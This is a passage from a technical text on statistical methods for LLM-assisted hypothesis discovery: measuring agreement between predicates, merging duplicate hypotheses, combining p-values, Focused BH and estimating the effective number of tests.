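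Judges do worse when they must give a finer score. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge rated how closely five answers agreed in meaning. Its rating matched the consensus of two experts exactly on 66% of 100 sets of answers and came within one point on 91%.

Negation and scope remain difficult. *Scope* is the part of a statement that a word such as "not" or "every" applies to. "Does not cite a source for every claim" is true of an answer with one uncited claim, while "does not cite a source for any claim" is true only if every claim lacks a source. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a judge decided whether a negated question still negated the whole original. The judge rejected 17% of about 127,000 questions, and 84% of those used "never", which it read as adding a claim about time. Agreement on this point in a validation sample was 77%.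 *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed sharply between a negation written as a prefix and the same negation written with "not". A judge that interprets "is unhelpful" correctly could therefore still misinterpret "is not helpful".

Judges can also treat duplicates as distinct. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that judges choosing among "equivalent", "minor" and "material" differences tend to mark mere rephrasing as material.

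A rubric for comparing hypotheses about text should have separate items for whether two claims concern the same feature, point in the same direction, and have the same scope and strength. The analyst should then label some merged and some unmerged pairs by hand, including pairs that claim opposite directions. If 9 of 100 merged pairs should have stayed separate, the true error rate for merges is probably between 5% and 16%.

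### Agreement of denotations

The third method compares two columns of the annotation matrix. In the apology example, the validator found an apology in 100 of the 400 answers. Suppose that "says sorry" is true of 90 answers, and that 80 answers satisfy both predicates. Then 20 answers satisfy only the first, 10 satisfy only the second, and 290 satisfy neither. Three measures summarise these counts:

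- *Jaccard overlap* is the number of texts that satisfy both predicates divided by the number that satisfy at least one: 80/110 = 0.73.
- *F1* is twice the number that satisfy both, divided by the sum of the two column totals: 160/190 = 0.84.
- The *phi correlation* is the ordinary correlation between two columns of 0s and 1s: (80 × 290 − 20 × 10)/√(100 × 300 × 90 × 310) = 0.80.

Jaccard and F1 always rank pairs in the same order and ignore texts that satisfy neither predicate. Phi takes those texts into account and is about 0 for unrelated predicates. It equals −1 for "contains an apology" and "contains no apology". Those two predicates give the same p-value in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, so only the absolute value of phi matters there.

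These measures take almost no extra computation if the pipeline has already filled in the annotation matrix. Otherwise, checking 60 predicates on 400 texts takes 24,000 validator calls, while comparing the wording of every pair of predicates takes 1,770 judgements. The measures are also unstable for rare predicates. For example, if two predicates are each true of eight texts, their Jaccard overlap is 0.60 when they share six texts and 0.78 when they share seven.

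*Explaining Datasets in Words* reports both F1 and the surface score for predicates that an algorithm learned from DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 topic classes. The table pairs some reference topics with the learned predicate that best matched each.

| Reference topic | Learned topic | Surface score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | film | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| school | schools | 1.0 | 0.97 |
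| athlete | sports | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| animal | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| artist | music | 0.5 | 0.37 |

"Athlete" and "sports" have different meanings but apply to almost the same entries, presumably because the sports entries in this collection are nearly all about athletes. "Artist" and "music" have the same surface score as that pair but overlap far less. "Artist" covers 7% of the entries and "music" 12%, so their F1 of 0.37 means that about half of the artist entries also count as music, and about 30% of the music entries also count as artists. Even two columns with the identical wording "film" have an F1 of only 0.91, probably because one came from the dataset's own labels and the other from a language model.

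### When one predicate contains another

Two predicates can have low agreement even when one implies the other. Suppose "is about a sports team" is true of 50 texts in 1,000, and "is about sports" is true of those 50 and 150 others. The remaining 800 satisfy neither. Phi is therefore 50 × 800/√(50 × 950 × 200 × 800) = 0.46, Jaccard is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. These are the highest values possible for predicates true of 5% and 20% of texts.

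Two predicates that are each true of 200 texts and share 114 of them also have a phi of 0.46, although neither contains the other. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by calculating, for each predicate, the share of its texts that also satisfy the other. The shares are 100% and 25% for the sports predicates, and both are 57% for the other pair.

The "animal" row in the DBPedia table is a real example. The reference topic covers 7% of entries and the learned predicate covers 14%, so F1 would be about 0.67 if every animal entry satisfied the learned predicate. The observed F1 is 0.65, so nearly every animal entry does.

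### How annotation errors change the agreement

Random annotation errors make true paraphrases look less alike. Suppose two predicates have the same meaning, and the validator misses 10% of the texts that satisfy them and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. Its errors are independent between the two wordings. If 200 of 1,000 texts truly satisfy the predicates, each column contains 180 correct 1s and 40 false ones. The two columns share about 164 of these 220, which gives a phi of 0.67. The effect is much larger for rare predicates.

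| Texts that truly satisfy both predicates | Jaccard | F1 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

A fixed rule such as "merge if phi is above 0.8" would therefore miss all of these pairs. It is better to compare phi with the correlation between two annotations of the same predicate. If those annotations correlate at 0.67, a phi of 0.60 between two predicates is about 90% of what perfect paraphrases would show. The second annotation should come from a different model or a person, since the same model may repeat its errors. When Byun and colleagues repeated an identical question to their judge with random variation switched off, none of its decisions changed.

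Errors that follow a pattern, such as the halo effect in the D5 team's breakfast example, can raise the agreement instead. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 airline reviews praise the flight, 50 praise the breakfast, and 40 praise both. The true phi is 0.25. If the validator also wrongly marks half of the other 260 reviews that praise the flight as praising the breakfast, phi rises to 0.66, about the same as for the paraphrases that are true of 20% of texts. Phi alone cannot distinguish such errors from real paraphrases, so the analyst has to read some of the texts.

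### Agreement that belongs to the dataset

Even with perfect annotation, predicates with different meanings can have identical columns, as predicates about shelter and earthquakes can in reports on a single disaster. In some of D5's synthetic problems, one corpus contains only English texts about sports and the other only French texts about art, so "is in English" and "is about sports" agree on every text. Adding French sports reports would give the two predicates different columns.

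Milder versions arise whenever an analyst pools two collections that differ in several ways. Suppose "uses a table" and "contains an apology" are each true of 80% of answers from model A and 20% from model B, and are unrelated within each model's answers. Both are true of 34% of the pooled answers, compared with the 25% expected if they were unrelated and each had an overall frequency of 50%. Phi is therefore (0.34 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.36 in the pooled answers, but 0 within each model's answers. The pooled value partly measures the differences that the analysis is meant to test, so a grouping rule based on it would favour merging hypotheses with large effects. Calculating phi within each collection avoids this.

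### Choosing a measure for the purpose

In the list for readers, the analyst should merge hypotheses by meaning. A judge with a written rubric should decide whether two hypotheses match, and the analyst should use embeddings only to narrow down the pairs to be judged. If two hypotheses have different meanings but nearly identical columns, both belong on the list, with a note that they can't be distinguished using this dataset. The analyst also needs a rule for turning the pairwise verdicts into groups, because A can match B and B can match C when A does not match C.

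The statistical correction should use phi within each collection, whatever the hypotheses mean. It should use the measured phi, without adjusting for errors in the columns, because the tests use those same columns. Ten paraphrases of a false claim whose columns have pairwise correlations of 0.67, each tested at 0.05, produce at least one false discovery about 19% of the time, compared with 5% if their columns were identical. Treating them as a single test would therefore understate the risk. Estimating an effective number of tests also starts from the full table of correlations. For tests on fresh texts, as in DISCO, the correction should still count every paraphrase.

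## Grouping and removing duplicates, before or after the tests

Methods for recognising duplicates compare two hypotheses at a time. To form groups from these pairwise results, an analyst has to decide how to combine matches, which wording should represent each group, and whether to merge duplicates before or after testing. Of these choices, the timing of the merge affects error rates the most.

### AutoDiscovery's procedure

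AutoDiscovery, the system that searches datasets for surprising findings, tries up to 500 hypotheses in each run. Agarwal and colleagues remove duplicates once, when the run has used up this budget:

1. An embedding model represents each hypothesis as a list of numbers.
2. A program builds a tree by *hierarchical clustering*. Every hypothesis starts as its own cluster, and the two closest clusters join, again and again, until one is left.
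3. Working up from the closest pairs, the program takes one representative from each side of a join. It shows both to GPT-4o, with a breakdown of each into context, variables and relationships.
4. GPT-4o answers several times whether the two are equivalent. Its instructions require identical contexts, the same variables under any names, and equivalent relationships.
5. If more than 0.7 of the answers are yes, the clusters merge. Otherwise they stay separate.

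Using the tree requires far fewer comparisons, since 500 hypotheses form 124,750 pairs but the tree has only 499 joins. Asking several times makes borderline merges rarer. If GPT-4o would answer yes to a pair 60% of the time, requiring at least eight yes answers out of ten lowers the probability of a merge from 60% with a single answer to 17%. Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

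The tree can also cause the procedure to miss duplicates. Suppose the embeddings place "cites a source" closest to "does not cite a source", a common error of embedding models. GPT-4o correctly keeps the two separate, but the procedure, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, then skips later joins that involve this unmerged pair. If "gives references" joins the tree one step higher, GPT-4o never compares it with "cites a source". Comparing every hypothesis with its few nearest neighbours, wherever they are in the tree, would catch most such cases.

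The hand check of 120 merged pairs could not reveal missed duplicates, and it had other weaknesses. The annotators had co-written the paper, and they were told to accept "near-duplicates in meaning", a looser standard than the identical contexts GPT-4o had to find. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 for two other checks in the same paper.

*Functional Entropy* (2026) has a similar gap. A language model grouped computer programs that it judged to do the same thing, and running the programs showed that over 93% of them were grouped with programs that behaved the same way. This check gives little information about equivalent programs that ended up in different groups. An entailment model put nearly all the programs into a single group, which is useless but would get a perfect score on a test for missed duplicates. A validation therefore needs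 to check pairs within groups and pairs across groups. With 60 hypotheses in 20 groups of three, there are 60 pairs within groups and 1,710 across them. Most pairs in a random sample of the 1,710 would be obvious non-matches, so it is better to check the most similar pairs that the procedure put in different groups.

### Chaining

Two hypotheses can both match a third without matching each other. For example, a judge might match "expresses regret" with both "contains an apology" and "expresses sadness", but reject a match between the last two. If all three end up in one group because of "expresses regret", statisticians call this *chaining*.

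Whether it happens depends on the *linkage*, the rule for merging clusters that contain several items. Single linkage merges two clusters if any pair of items, one from each cluster, reaches the similarity threshold. Complete linkage requires every such pair to reach it, and average linkage requires the mean similarity over those pairs to reach it. Suppose the similarities are 0.90 for apology and regret, 0.85 for regret and sadness, and 0.60 for apology and sadness. The table gives the number of groups.

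| Threshold | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AutoDiscovery compares only the groups' representatives, so its result depends on which hypothesis represents the first two. The sadness hypothesis joins their group if the representative is "expresses regret", but not if it is "contains an apology".

Single linkage is very sensitive to false matches because a single one can merge two whole groups. With the 60 hypotheses in 20 true groups of three, a judge might match every real paraphrase but also wrongly match 1% of the 1,710 other pairs, or about 17 pairs. If these errors fall at random, about six groups remain on average instead of 20, and one of them usually contains most of the hypotheses.

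Complete linkage has the opposite problem, because one missed match can split a group of true paraphrases. If the judge recognises each true paraphrase 90% of the time, independently, all three pairs in a group of three match 73% of the time. In a group of eight, all 28 pairs match only 5% of the time. Average linkage is usually a sensible compromise. Reading the largest groups by hand is an easy way to find chains.

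### Asking the proposer not to repeat itself

Showing a proposer its earlier hypotheses can prevent some duplicates. AutoDiscovery searches a tree in which each new hypothesis builds on a branch of earlier experiments. It shows the proposer the experiments on the current branch, with an instruction not to repeat them. It doesn't show the other branches, so two branches can still produce the same hypothesis.

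Pope and colleagues describe an optional mechanism that uses a summary of earlier hypotheses to discourage duplicates. After the first ten hypotheses, a program sorts them into up to five clusters by their embeddings and picks the hypothesis nearest the centre of each. A language model summarises the themes of the chosen hypotheses, and the next prompts include an instruction to find differences that the summary does not cover. The program updates the summary after every ten further hypotheses that pass a test designed for hypotheses arriving one at a time. The prompts also list any earlier hypotheses about the same groups of texts.

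Such prompts change what the proposer finds as well as how often it repeats itself. Once it has described the large differences, an instruction to find something new pushes it towards small or imaginary ones, so later proposals may contain a higher share of false claims. The prompt can safely show earlier wordings, but if it also shows which of them passed, the validation texts used to test them have influenced the later proposals and can't be reused as an independent test.

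### Grouping before the tests

Merging duplicates before testing leaves fewer tests, so the Bonferroni threshold can be less strict. The merging is safe if it ignores the *outcome labels*, which record the collection each text came from. If models A and B really apologise equally often, any gap between them in the sample is due to chance in which answers carry which label. Grouping by wording does not depend on that chance, so a representative chosen by wording still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Katsevich and colleagues used the same reasoning in a genetic study. They dropped every disease with fewer than 50 cases, which left 3,265, and did not correct for this step because it did not involve the genetic variant they were testing.

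Similarity between columns of the annotation matrix is also safe if the analyst calculates it on the pooled texts without using the labels. Calculating phi within each collection uses the labels, but the risk is small in large samples. When two predicates behave the same way in both collections, their average correlation within the collections carries almost no information about the gap between the collections. To avoid the risk, an analyst can form the groups on the exploration half of the data and test them on the validation half.

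An analyst who tests ten wordings and reports only the one with the smallest p-value, as if it were a single test at 0.05, has the error rate of all ten tests together, such as the 19% calculated earlier for columns with correlations of 0.67. Picking the wording with the largest gap between the collections, or the one that best separates two models, creates the same problem but is harder to notice. If the columns are identical, all the p-values are equal and the choice makes no difference.

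Good label-blind choices include the most central wording in a group, the first one proposed, and the one a person finds clearest. The analyst can also combine all the wordings in a group into one new column, in which a text gets a 1 if most of the wordings hold for it. Suppose the validator misses 10% of true cases and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, with independent errors for each wording. A majority vote over three wordings would miss 2.8% of true cases and wrongly accept 0.7% of the others. In practice the gain is smaller, because the wordings share some errors.

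### One p-value for each group

Another option is to test every wording and combine the p-values. The combined p-value tests the null hypothesis that every claim in the group is false. If the claims are paraphrases of each other, this is the same as the null hypothesis for any one of them. If the group contains two different claims by mistake, a small combined p-value is evidence only that at least one of them is true.

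If three wordings of one hypothesis have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, Bonferroni within the group multiplies the smallest by the number of wordings, which gives 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. This is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another.

The *Simes method* sorts the p-values, multiplies each by the number of wordings, divides by its rank, and takes the smallest result. Here the three results are 3 × 0.01/1, 3 × 0.02/2 and 3 × 0.03/3, all equal to 0.03. The Simes value is never larger than the Bonferroni value. It is at or below a level *q* exactly when running Benjamini-Hochberg on the group alone at level *q* would report at least one wording.

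Liu and Xie (2018) introduced the *Cauchy combination test* for genetic data. It converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − *p*)π) and averages the results. The three p-values become 31.8, 15.9 and 10.6, and their average, *T*, is 19.4. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π, or about 0.016. For small p-values, the result is close to their harmonic mean.

| p-values in the group | Bonferroni | Simes | Cauchy |
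|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.01, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.059 |

The row of equal p-values shows why Bonferroni is needlessly conservative for close paraphrases. In the last row, the p-value of 0.99 contributes −31.8 to the Cauchy sum, which cancels the contribution from the p-value of 0.01. This can happen with one-sided tests if a group includes the opposite claim by mistake.

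Simes is valid for independent tests and under *positive dependence*. Roughly, positive dependence means that when the p-value for one true null hypothesis is larger, the others tend to be larger too, or at least no smaller. *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) connects this condition to the one under which Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics and no negative correlations meet the condition, and tests of paraphrases on the same texts should come close to meeting it.

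Two-sided tests are harder to analyse, and it is still unknown whether Simes is valid for normal statistics under every pattern of correlation. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proved that it is valid under any correlation for three tests at the 0.05 level, such as tests of three wordings of one hypothesis. For any other fixed number of tests, Zhang proved validity at sufficiently small levels but gave no numerical cutoff. At the levels these proofs cover, the error rate equals the nominal level only when the tests form independent sets with identical p-values inside each set. Exact paraphrases meet this condition, so Simes is not conservative for them.

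The Cauchy p-value is exact when the p-values are independent or identical, and approximate in between. Liu and Xie proved that the actual error rate approaches the nominal rate as the significance level goes to zero, provided each pair of test statistics has a joint normal distribution. In their simulations, with 5 to 500 p-values and 150 correlation patterns, the error rate was generally close to the nominal rate, and closer at smaller significance levels.

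There is no such guarantee at ordinary significance levels. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, studied one-sided tests that all have the same positive correlation. The usual cutoff stays accurate only if the correlation shrinks fast enough as the number of tests grows. In an extreme case with weak correlation and an enormous number of tests, the Cauchy test rejects a true null hypothesis about half the time. A group of three to ten wordings is far from that extreme. But *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) notes that the Cauchy method appears to reject too often when normal statistics have nonnegative correlations, a case where Simes is safe. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) warns of noticeable inflation under arbitrary dependence.

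The 0.016 in the example is therefore less reliable than the 0.03. Speed was a large part of the Cauchy method's appeal in genetics. It combined the p-values for 15,279 genes in about ten seconds, while methods based on shuffling took nearly 12 days. But shuffling is also fast when there are only a few dozen columns of 0s and 1s.

Multiplying the Simes p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* for *k* wordings makes it valid under any dependence. For three wordings the factor is 1.83 and the p-value rises to 0.055, so plain Bonferroni does better here. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) finds that the correction needed for this validity grows like the logarithm of the number of p-values, for both Simes and Cauchy.

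Simes is a good default for paraphrases checked on shared texts, and Bonferroni is the safe choice when a group may contain opposed or unrelated claims. The group p-values can then go into Benjamini-Hochberg as if each group were one hypothesis. Katsevich and colleagues proved that this procedure controls the false discovery rate when the group p-values come from Simes and the individual p-values are positively dependent.

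### Deleting duplicates after Benjamini-Hochberg

Many pipelines test every hypothesis string and merge duplicates afterwards. Pope and colleagues apply Benjamini-Hochberg to all their hypotheses, then cluster the validated ones by how similarly they score a shared set of texts. From the more central half of each cluster, they keep the hypothesis that best separates the two models. They rightly use the resulting short list only as a reading aid, because the false discovery guarantee applies to the full list and not the short one.

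The program sets the number of clusters in such a list to between three and eight, so that number is not a count of findings either. In the persona experiment described earlier, about 35 validated hypotheses came from a single added instruction, yet this method would have returned at least three representatives.

The guarantee fails because deletion changes the denominator of the false discovery proportion, and the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold was calculated for the list before deletion. In the 29-string example, deletion changed the proportion from one false string in 11 to one false finding in two.

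Katsevich and colleagues simulated 3,000 genetic variants in 100 blocks of 30, with strong correlations inside each block and a real effect in ten blocks. In one run, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% produced a list in which 8% of the variants were false. Keeping only the variant with the smallest p-value in each block, as geneticists usually do, raised the false share to 36%, or five blocks out of 14. The share rose because each block with a real effect had contributed many variants to the list, and each false block only a few.

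### Focused BH

*Focused BH* is the modified procedure, mentioned earlier, that Katsevich and colleagues propose for lists that will be merged. Suppose an analyst reports every string with a p-value of at most *t*. If there are *m* strings, the expected number of false ones is at most *m* × *t*. Benjamini-Hochberg in effect divides this by the number of strings that pass, and accepts the largest *t* for which the ratio is at most *q*. Focused BH divides by the number of discoveries left after filtering:

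estimated false share = *m* × *t* / (number left after filtering)

The analyst tries each observed p-value as the threshold *t*, applies the filter to the strings that pass, and calculates the estimate. The result is the filtered list at the largest *t* with an estimate of at most *q*.

In the example with 29 strings, suppose the ten wordings of the true hypothesis each have p = 0.00001, the doubtful second hypothesis has p = 0.012, and the smallest p-value among the 18 weak hypotheses is 0.51. The target is 10%.

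| Threshold *t* | Strings that pass | Left after merging | Benjamini-Hochberg estimate | Focused BH estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.012 | 11 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

At a p-value cutoff of 0.012, the Focused BH estimate is 29 × 0.012/2 = 0.17, which is above the target, so the procedure drops the doubtful hypothesis and reports only the true one. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps both because it counts the ten wordings separately in its denominator.

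The filter here is allowed to keep the wording with the smallest p-value in each group, because Focused BH still corrects for all 29 strings. The same choice was a mistake when the analyst counted the group as one test.

#### When the guarantee holds

The analyst must fix the filter in advance. Katsevich and colleagues then prove control of the false discovery rate in two situations that matter for text hypotheses:

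- The p-values are positively dependent and the filter is *monotonic*, which means that smaller p-values and additional passing strings never reduce the number of discoveries left.
- The p-value for each true null hypothesis is independent of all the others. The filter may then be monotonic, or any rule that depends only on which strings passed.

Merging by groups formed before testing is monotonic, meaning that another passing string never lowers the number of findings, because it either belongs to a group already on the list or adds a new one. Clustering only the discoveries, after the tests, may lower it. Suppose "contains an apology" and "expresses sadness" pass and count as two findings. If "expresses regret" then passes too and is close to both, single linkage joins all three, and the count falls to one. The simplest way to avoid this is to cluster all the strings before testing and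 keep those groups.

Positive dependence is harder to guarantee across a whole list of hypotheses than within a group of paraphrases. For example, "has a formal tone" and "has an informal tone" are negatively correlated, and a long list will usually contain such pairs. Pipelines that draw fresh texts for each hypothesis, such as DISCO, avoid this problem because their tests are independent.

Katsevich and colleagues give a stricter version that holds for any filter and any dependence. It first divides the number left by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which makes every estimate about four times larger with 29 strings. They suggest that family-wise error control, which still holds after any deletion, may be simpler. Bonferroni at 10% has a threshold of 0.1/29 = 0.0034 here, and also leaves only the true hypothesis.

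#### What it costs

Focused BH is never more lenient than Benjamini-Hochberg on the same strings, and it is usually stricter than grouping in advance. With 29 strings, a second finding needs a p-value of at most 2 × 0.10/29 = 0.007. With 20 groups formed before testing, the limit is 2 × 0.10/20 = 0.010, so a second hypothesis with p = 0.008 would pass only with the groups. The limits differ because *m* × *t* counts each wording of a claim as a separate chance of error, even when all the wordings pass or fail together.

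Shuffling the labels can recover some of this loss. The analyst repeats the tests on shuffled data, applies the filter each time, and replaces *m* × *t* with the average number of discoveries that remain after filtering. If the ten wordings have identical columns, that average is about 20 × 0.012 = 0.24 at the doubtful threshold, and the estimate falls from 0.17 to 0.12. In the run with 3,000 variants, ordinary Focused BH found six of the ten real blocks and the shuffled version found eight. Neither found a false one. Katsevich and colleagues have no proof that the shuffled version controls the false discovery rate, though it did in their simulations.

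Their analysis of breast cancer data is closer to the problem with text hypotheses. They tested about 14,000 descriptions of biological processes, many of which overlap, and used a program called REVIGO to group the discoveries by similarity of meaning.

| Method | Discoveries before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 122 | 23 |
| Focused BH, 10% | 83 | 15 |
| Holm (family-wise), 10% | 49 | 8 |

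Holm's method is a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. The 23 findings in the top row have no error guarantee, and in related simulations the same combination of steps exceeded its target error rate. The 15 findings from Focused BH may not have a guarantee either, because it is unclear whether REVIGO's filter is monotonic, but Focused BH stayed within its target in those simulations.

Grouping in advance is better for most text analyses, since the wordings are available before any test. Focused BH is useful when every string has already been tested, or when readers want to see both the individual wordings and the merged list. It controls the false discovery rate in both lists if the tests are positively dependent and the filter is monotonic.

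### What to report

A reader needs at least the number of strings proposed, the number of groups tested and the number of groups rejected (29, 20 and 1 in the example). The report should also name the judge and its rubric or threshold, the linkage, and the rule for choosing representatives, and state whether the analyst fixed them before seeing any test results. An appendix can list the strings in each group so readers can undo a merge they disagree with.

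The counts should come with a sensitivity check, because changing the merging threshold can raise or lower the number of discoveries. The table shows the results of applying Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to the 29 strings under three groupings, all made before testing.

| Merging threshold | Groups tested | Limit for the doubtful hypothesis (p = 0.012) | Groups rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the ten wordings form three groups | 22 | 0.018 | 4 |
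| Medium: the ten wordings form one group | 20 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Loose: the 18 weak hypotheses also shrink to 13 groups | 15 | 0.013 | 2 |

The strict threshold leaves duplicates of the true hypothesis, which raise the rank of the doubtful one. The loose threshold merges unrelated weak hypotheses, which reduces the number of tests. The doubtful hypothesis passes at both thresholds, although the evidence for it is the same in all three rows. A finding that passes or fails depending on the duplicate-removal threshold belongs in the report with a warning.

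Two methods can merge the same number of hypotheses and still disagree about which ones to merge. Byun and colleagues chose their embedding threshold so that it matched about the same share of pairs as their other methods. Word overlap, embeddings and a language model then agreed with each other on 85% to 89% of pairs. No threshold they tried made the methods agree completely.

Running several groupings and presenting the one with the most attractive list is another form of selection on the results. Katsevich and colleagues offer a correction that works for a small number of filters fixed in advance, under the same conditions of positive dependence and monotonic filters. With three groupings and an overall target of 10%, the analyst finds a single p-value threshold at which the Focused BH estimate is at most 3.3% for every grouping, and can then report whichever list is most useful. Naming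 one grouping as the main analysis before testing, and showing the others only as a check, usually loses less power.

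## Estimating the effective number of tests

Counting every paraphrase as a separate test makes the Bonferroni correction too strict when the paraphrases share their texts, and counting them all as one test makes it too lenient. In the earlier example, ten paraphrases of a false claim, with correlations of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.05 each, had a 12% chance of at least one false discovery. Solving 1 − 0.95^*M* = 0.12 gives *M* ≈ 2.5, so the ten correlated tests need the same correction as two and a half independent ones. This *M* is the *effective number of tests*. In general,

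*M* = log(1 − family-wise error rate) / log(1 − threshold for each test)

An analyst who knew *M* could use a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/*M* instead of 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests run. The *Šidák threshold*, 1 − 0.95^(1/*M*), is slightly less strict and is exact for independent tests. But *M* depends on the family-wise error rate, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

### A shortcut from genetics

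The idea comes from studies that test many genetic variants for links to a disease. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of neighbours give similar results. Geneticists could find the right threshold with a permutation test, which repeats the analysis on shuffled disease labels, but this was slow. In *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies using generalized linear models*, Halle, Bakke and colleagues (2016) report that 500,000 shuffles for the 8,970 variants on one chromosome took 85 hours.

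In 2001, Cheverud proposed estimating the effective number of tests directly from the correlations between the variants. Nyholt rewrote Cheverud's formula in 2004, and Li and Ji published an alternative in 2005. Gao, Starmer and Martin (2008) published another in *A multiple testing correction method for genetic association studies using correlated single nucleotide polymorphisms*, as did Galwey (2009) in *A new measure of the effective number of tests*.

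### Why the annotation matrix supplies the correlations

The formulas need the correlations between the test statistics, which can be computed from the annotation matrix. In the example from the section on duplicates, 100 of 400 answers contain an apology, 90 say sorry, and 80 do both. If model A's sample happens to contain unusually many answers with an apology, most of them also say sorry, so the gap between the models grows for both predicates.

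When the labels are unrelated to the texts, the correlation between two predicates' gaps is exactly phi, the correlation between their columns. Each gap is a weighted sum of the 0s and 1s in the predicate's column, with a weight of 1/200 for each text from model A and −1/200 for each text from model B. Shuffling the labels changes which texts get which weight, but each shuffle gives every predicate the same weights. The covariance of two gaps is therefore a constant times the covariance of their columns. The constant cancels when the covariance is divided by the gaps' standard deviations, which leaves phi, here 0.80.

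Halle, Bakke and colleagues derive the same result for a broad family of regression models that includes logistic regression. The result holds if the model contains no other variables, and it holds approximately if the other variables are unrelated to the predicates. An analyst who adjusts for a variable such as the prompt's topic may need their more general formula.

If some of the differences between the collections are real, the input should be phi computed within each collection and averaged over the two. If the test compares paired answers to the same prompts, it should be the correlation between the columns of paired differences. If the pipeline draws fresh texts for each hypothesis, the correlations are zero and the effective number of tests is *m*.

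### What the eigenvalues measure

All four formulas start from the *eigenvalues* of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of hypotheses. Suppose an analyst replaces the columns for 12 hypotheses with 12 new scores, each a weighted combination of the original columns. The analyst chooses weights that make the scores uncorrelated, with the first score capturing as much of the variation as possible, the second as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variation one score captures, in units where each original hypothesis contributes 1, so the 12 eigenvalues add up to 12.

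If all the hypotheses are unrelated, no score can capture more than one hypothesis's worth of variation, and every eigenvalue is 1. If four columns are identical, a single score captures all their variation, so they produce one eigenvalue of 4 and three of 0. A group of *k* columns that all have the same correlation *r* with one another produces one eigenvalue of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* and *k* − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − *r*. For example, four columns with correlations of 0.9 produce one eigenvalue of 3.7 and three of 0.1.

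### The four formulas

In the table, λ stands for an eigenvalue and *V* for the sample variance of all *m* eigenvalues.

| Formula | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|
| Nyholt | 1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − *V*/*m*) |
| Li-Ji | Sum over the eigenvalues of the part after the decimal point, plus 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1 |
| Galwey | (sum of √λ)² / (sum of λ) |
| Gao | How many eigenvalues, starting from the largest, it takes to exceed 99.5% of their total |

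Every formula gives 1 when all the columns are identical. When none of the columns are correlated, the Nyholt, Li-Ji and Galwey formulas give *m*. Gao's formula can give slightly less, because with more than 200 unrelated tests the last few eigenvalues aren't needed to reach 99.5%. The formulas differ in how they treat cases between these extremes.

### Twelve hypotheses in three groups

Suppose a proposer writes three unrelated claims in four wordings each. If the wordings in each group have identical columns, the eigenvalues are 4, 4, 4 and nine zeros, and there are only three distinct tests.

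- Nyholt: the squared distances of the eigenvalues from their mean of 1 add up to 3 × 9 + 9 × 1 = 36, so *V* = 36/11 = 3.27. The result is 1 + 11 × (1 − 3.27/12) = 9.
- Li-Ji: each eigenvalue of 4 contributes 1, and the zeros contribute nothing, which gives 3.
- Galwey: the square roots add up to 6, and 36/12 = 3.
- Gao: three eigenvalues account for all the variation, so the result is 3.

Now suppose the wordings within each group have correlations of 0.9. There are three eigenvalues of 3.7 and nine of 0.1.

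- Nyholt: *V* falls to 2.65, and the result is 9.6.
- Li-Ji: the large eigenvalues contribute 1.7 each and the small ones 0.1 each, so the total is 5.1 + 0.9 = 6.0.
- Galwey: the square roots add up to 3 × 1.924 + 9 × 0.316 = 8.62, and 8.62²/12 = 6.2.
- Gao: the three large eigenvalues cover 92.5% of the variation. Eight of the small ones raise this to 99.2%, so all 12 are needed.

The next table converts each result to a threshold for a family-wise error rate of 5%. The "correct value" row comes from direct calculation for one-sided tests with jointly normal statistics.

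| | Identical columns: effective number | Bonferroni / Šidák threshold | Correlation 0.9: effective number | Bonferroni / Šidák threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyholt | 9 | 0.0056 / 0.0057 | 9.6 | 0.0052 / 0.0053 |
| Li-Ji | 3 | 0.0167 / 0.0170 | 6.0 | 0.0083 / 0.0085 |
| Galwey | 3 | 0.0167 / 0.0170 | 6.2 | 0.0081 / 0.0083 |
| Gao | 3 | 0.0167 / 0.0170 | 12 | 0.0042 / 0.0043 |
| No adjustment | 12 | 0.0042 / 0.0043 | 12 | 0.0042 / 0.0043 |
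| Correct value | 3 | 0.0167 / 0.0170 | 6.1 | 0.0082 / 0.0083 |

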